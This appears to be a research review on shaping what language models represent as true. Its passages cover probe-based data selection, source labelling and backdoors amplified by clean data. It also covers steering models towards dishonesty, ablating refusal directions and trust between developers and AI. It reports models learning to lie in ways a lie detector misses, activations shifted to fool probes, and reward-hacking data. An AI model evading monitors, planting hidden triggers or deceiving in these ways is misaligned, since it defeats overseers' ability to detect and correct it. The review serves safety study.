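Tracing a behavior to training documents doesn't guarantee that removing them will fix it, as Coalson and colleagues found with toxicity. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on a small model's toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores reflected toxic passages, but also common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Suppressing about 2% of tokens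 during pretraining instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency. Finding the tokens responsible for a falsehood would be harder, because false statements use the same words as true ones.

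## Risks of shaping what a model represents as true

Labels, grouped text and synthetic documents give developers some control over what a model represents as true, but using them carries risks. The best-supported risk is that a probe becomes a poor measure once a developer has used it to choose the training data. There is also fairly good evidence that models inherit the errors of whoever judged their sources. The experiments on corrupted data are convincing, but most involve fine-tuning small models. Fears about misuse of an honesty direction rest largely on analogy with other directions, and the risk of a loss of trust between models and developers is so far supported only by argument.

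### Choosing data with a probe

Suppose a developer scores documents with a truth probe that also responds to formal style, so that

score = accuracy + formality

Suppose a probe's score for a document is the sum of the document's accuracy and its formality. Both quantities average 0 over the corpus and are normally distributed with the same spread and no correlation. If the developer uses the probe to select documents with an average score of 2, their average accuracy is only 1, so the score overstates the improvement in accuracy by a factor of two. A model trained on these documents might also come to represent formal statements as more likely to be true, which would look like success when measured with the same probe.

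Chance also inflates the score of the mixture that looks best. If a developer compares 20 equally good data mixtures, each with a true AUROC of 0.70 and a measurement error of about 0.03, the highest score will average about 0.76. Testing the top-scoring mixture again on new statements would correct this error but not the bias towards formality, because the probe would still have that bias.

No published experiment appears to have tested a model pretrained on documents selected with a truth probe. The closest study concerns post-training. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a lie detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used it to help label pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. Their simulated labellers preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time if the detector missed it, but seldom if the detector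 caught it. When models learned only from this fixed set of replies, fewer than 25% of their answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates. When models generated their own replies during training, more than 85% of their answers could be deceptive, because they could discover lies that the detector missed. Either a more sensitive detector or a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model prevented this.

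Choosing documents from an existing corpus resembles the fixed-set case. Repeatedly generating synthetic documents, keeping those the probe scores highly and generating more like them is closer to the dangerous case.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models directly against a probe, adjusting the models' weights to lower its score. With a fixed probe, the score reached its target but the models kept giving harmful answers. Updating the probe after every training step made harmful answers much rarer. The same method with dishonesty probes raised Qwen3-14B's honesty on MASK from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New linear probes could still detect dishonesty, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. The honesty scores may be slightly too high because the researchers also used the 100 MASK prompts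 to pick the best checkpoints.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its version of the harmfulness experiment, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 training steps, while a newly fitted linear probe scored 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 steps on one model, the original probe scored 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. The decline was much smaller when the probe's score served only as a reward, without gradients passing through the probe. Selecting data doesn't pass gradients through the probe either, which is a reason to expect milder damage.

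Fel and colleagues propose five ways of checking a concept after training, each less tied to the original probe than the one before:

1. Reuse the original probe.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Fit a nonlinear probe at that layer.
4. Read a different layer.
5. Have a separate model judge the text.

The nonlinear probe is useful because it can detect a concept that training has hidden from linear probes. When one method was used to erase information about photo backgrounds from an image model, a new linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98.

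After pretraining a new model, a developer has to fit a new probe, because models trained from different starting weights don't share directions. But if the new probe learns from the same labelled statements, it may learn the same bias towards formality. To avoid this, the developer could choose data using probes for some subjects and kinds of lie, and reserve other subjects and kinds of lie, written in different styles, for the final test. That test should also include a measure of behaviour that doesn't depend on activations, such as MASK. Nutter and colleagues took a small precaution of this kind. They had kept only the layers where a truth probe scored at least 0.95 on its own training statements, so they also checked those layers on held-out statements.

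A probe can also fail to find the relevant data. Fel and colleagues studied OLMo 3, which becomes much more sycophantic during preference training. A language model classified fewer than 1% of the training replies as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected replies than preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs of replies that a sycophancy probe had picked out reduced the behaviour only slightly. The likely cause is a consistent difference between the preferred replies, mostly from a large model, and the rejected ones, from a small model. A probe that scores replies one at a time can't detect a signal that exists only in the comparison between them. If a truth direction likewise depends on how documents relate to one another, as the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis implies, scoring documents separately may miss the relevant data.

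### Who decides what is reliable

Someone has to decide which documents get a reliability label, and the model can learn that person's mistakes. In experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, models learned the occasional errors in text that carried a trusted tag.

Labelling by source takes the least effort, but it gives every claim from a source the same label. Suppose one website is right 90% of the time and another 40% of the time, and each makes 1,000 claims. If the developer labels the first "reliable" and the second "unreliable", 100 false claims get the reliable label and 400 true claims get the unreliable one, so a quarter of all the claims are mislabelled.

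Labelling individual claims that people can check avoids this. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes Scientist AI, a system that Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero is building on demonstrably true and false statements, such as that humans breathe oxygen or that the earth is flat. But most sentences on the web are harder to check than these, which limits how much can be labelled, and large models already separate simple truths from simple falsehoods well.

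A label could instead give the probability that a claim is true. In the example, claims from the first website would get 0.9 and claims from the second 0.4, which is right on average and presents no false claim as certain. Such a label also gives the model more information than a simple verdict, and the pretraining runs with quality scores suggest that finer labels can be more useful. But someone has to estimate the probabilities, and an estimate based on agreement between websites could give a popular misconception a high score. No study appears to have compared these three kinds of label on the same corpus.

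Contested questions are hard to label because people disagree about the evidence as well as the answer, but labels on other questions may still affect how a model answers them. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, tended to lean left politically when trained on popular truthfulness datasets. Existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences had a similar lean, and it was greater in larger models. The lean could come from the choice of statements in the datasets or from associations the models learned in pretraining. Either way, a developer can't assume that training a model on truth will leave its politics unchanged.

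Developers already make such judgements when they filter pretraining data, which is the best reply to this objection. A filter that keeps only "high-quality" pages favours some sources over others, usually less openly than a label would. Developers could publish their labelling rules and leave contested claims unlabelled. They could also train one model on the labelled text and another on the same text without labels, then compare how differently a truth probe scores opposing political statements in each.

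### Corrupted and diluted data

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Other effects appear only when a developer combines datasets. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when a prompt contains a particular cue. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on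 the first 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

The same thing happened with examples of reward hacking, each paired with a prompt that asked for it. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When it was instead trained on a dataset of the same size in which 80% of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. The model trained on this mixed dataset gave misaligned answers to only 4.5% of questions under an ordinary prompt, so a routine test would have missed the change.

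Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the cue always occur together, so nothing shows which of them goes with the hidden behaviour. Clean examples of the same task, without the cue, settle the question. The model predicts that the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, also from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the cue. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples have a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean ones. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and the strength stays at 0.03. The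 experiments mostly followed this pattern, since replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions removed the effect.

A corpus in which false documents carry a label, and accurate documents on the same subjects don't, has a structure that strengthens backdoors. The developer partly wants this, because the contrast teaches the model to produce the falsehoods only when the label is present. The danger comes from cues that nobody chose, such as a template that appears only in one batch of false documents. A user whose prompt resembles the template might then get the false account.

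Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal a document's source before mixing data, though they haven't tested this. This conflicts with using source labels, but a developer could keep the deliberate labels, block them in users' prompts and standardise the other features that reveal the source. The developer would also need to test models trained on the full mixture, because tests on each dataset alone could miss the backdoor.

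It is uncertain how far this applies to pretraining. Clarke and colleagues tested only a small image classifier and two fine-tuned language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Adding clean data also weakened the backdoor once poisoned examples averaged fewer than one per batch, and rare falsehoods in a web corpus could be spread as thinly. But dilution is not a dependable defence, because in earlier work that they cite, about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data.

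### Steering towards dishonesty

A clean honesty direction can push a model towards honesty or deception. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tries to reduce deception by subtracting the average deceptive activation from the average honest one and adding the difference to selected attention heads. Subtracting that difference instead would push the model towards deception.

Steering has produced better results for honesty than for dishonesty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports consistent gains on MASK in several model families when the steering is spread over many layers. In a pilot experiment for *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), adding a dishonesty direction to honest models had negligible or inconsistent effects on their answers to TruthfulQA questions. These experiments differ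 too much in their tests and methods to show that dishonesty is harder to induce.

A less entangled truth direction would probably make it easier to steer a model toward truth or away from it, because steering would do less damage to the rest of the output. The toxicity experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues gives this some support. But a direction that is good for detection isn't always good for steering, as Ying and colleagues found with their general truth direction.

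Whether oversight or misuse benefits more depends on who controls the activations. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, users can't steer it, and the developer gets a better monitor. If the weights are public, anyone can steer the model towards lying, or shift its activations along the probe's direction so that the probe classifies lies as honest. However, someone with the weights could already fine-tune the model to lie, so the direction would mainly save them effort.

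It would be more serious if honest behaviour depended on a single direction that someone could remove. This is a known weakness of refusal training. When Libon and colleagues removed refusal directions from a standard Llama 3 8B model, its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.76. For the models they had trained against updated harmfulness probes, the same attack changed the score by between −0.03 and 0.07. Those models rarely refused explicitly, so there was little refusal to remove, and many of their answers were disrupted text. A similar test would still be useful for any model trained to be honest. Researchers could remove the honesty direction and measure how much more often the model lies.

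### Trust between developers and models

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that advanced AIs may have good reason to distrust their developers. If a developer offers a misaligned AI payment for evidence about its goals, the AI might expect that the offer is a test and that no payment will follow, because developers routinely test models in invented situations. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) adds that developers have selected all the information a model has seen. They can't invent all of it, because a useful model needs a reasonably accurate picture of the world. But a developer who implants falsehoods gives a model one more reason to doubt the rest of what it has learned, including true statements about how the developer will treat it.

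Redwood Research replies that developers can make a model uncertain without deceiving it. They could tell it that some of what it has read about a topic, such as building weapons, is false, without saying which parts. This would probably keep most of the safety benefit. Redwood also proposes that developers never deceive AIs about deals, reserve a special string of text for honest messages, and compensate AIs that are harmed by helping developers.

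Forethought's draft turns the special string into a pair of tags. The company would promise not to lie between the tags and would block outsiders from using them. Its pretraining data would include records of how it applied the policy, with violations left in, and it would report publicly on its compliance. The draft would still allow false statements between the tags in pretraining data, so that models see real discussions of the policy. That exception may make the tags less effective, because they are a kind of source label, and models rely less on a label with a poor record of accuracy.

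There is little evidence that current models have become suspicious in this way. If anything, they seem to absorb planted text too readily, since explicit warnings did little to prevent this in experiments by Slocum and colleagues. This could change, and Forethought thinks advanced models may learn to tell real online conversations from synthetic ones.

Most methods for strengthening a truth representation, such as labeling documents, grouping them or adding accurate ones, don't require misleading the model. Fictional stories about honest AI are a harder case because they can make invented things seem real. Marking them as fiction would be more honest but might make them less effective, as it did in experiments by Nutter and colleagues.
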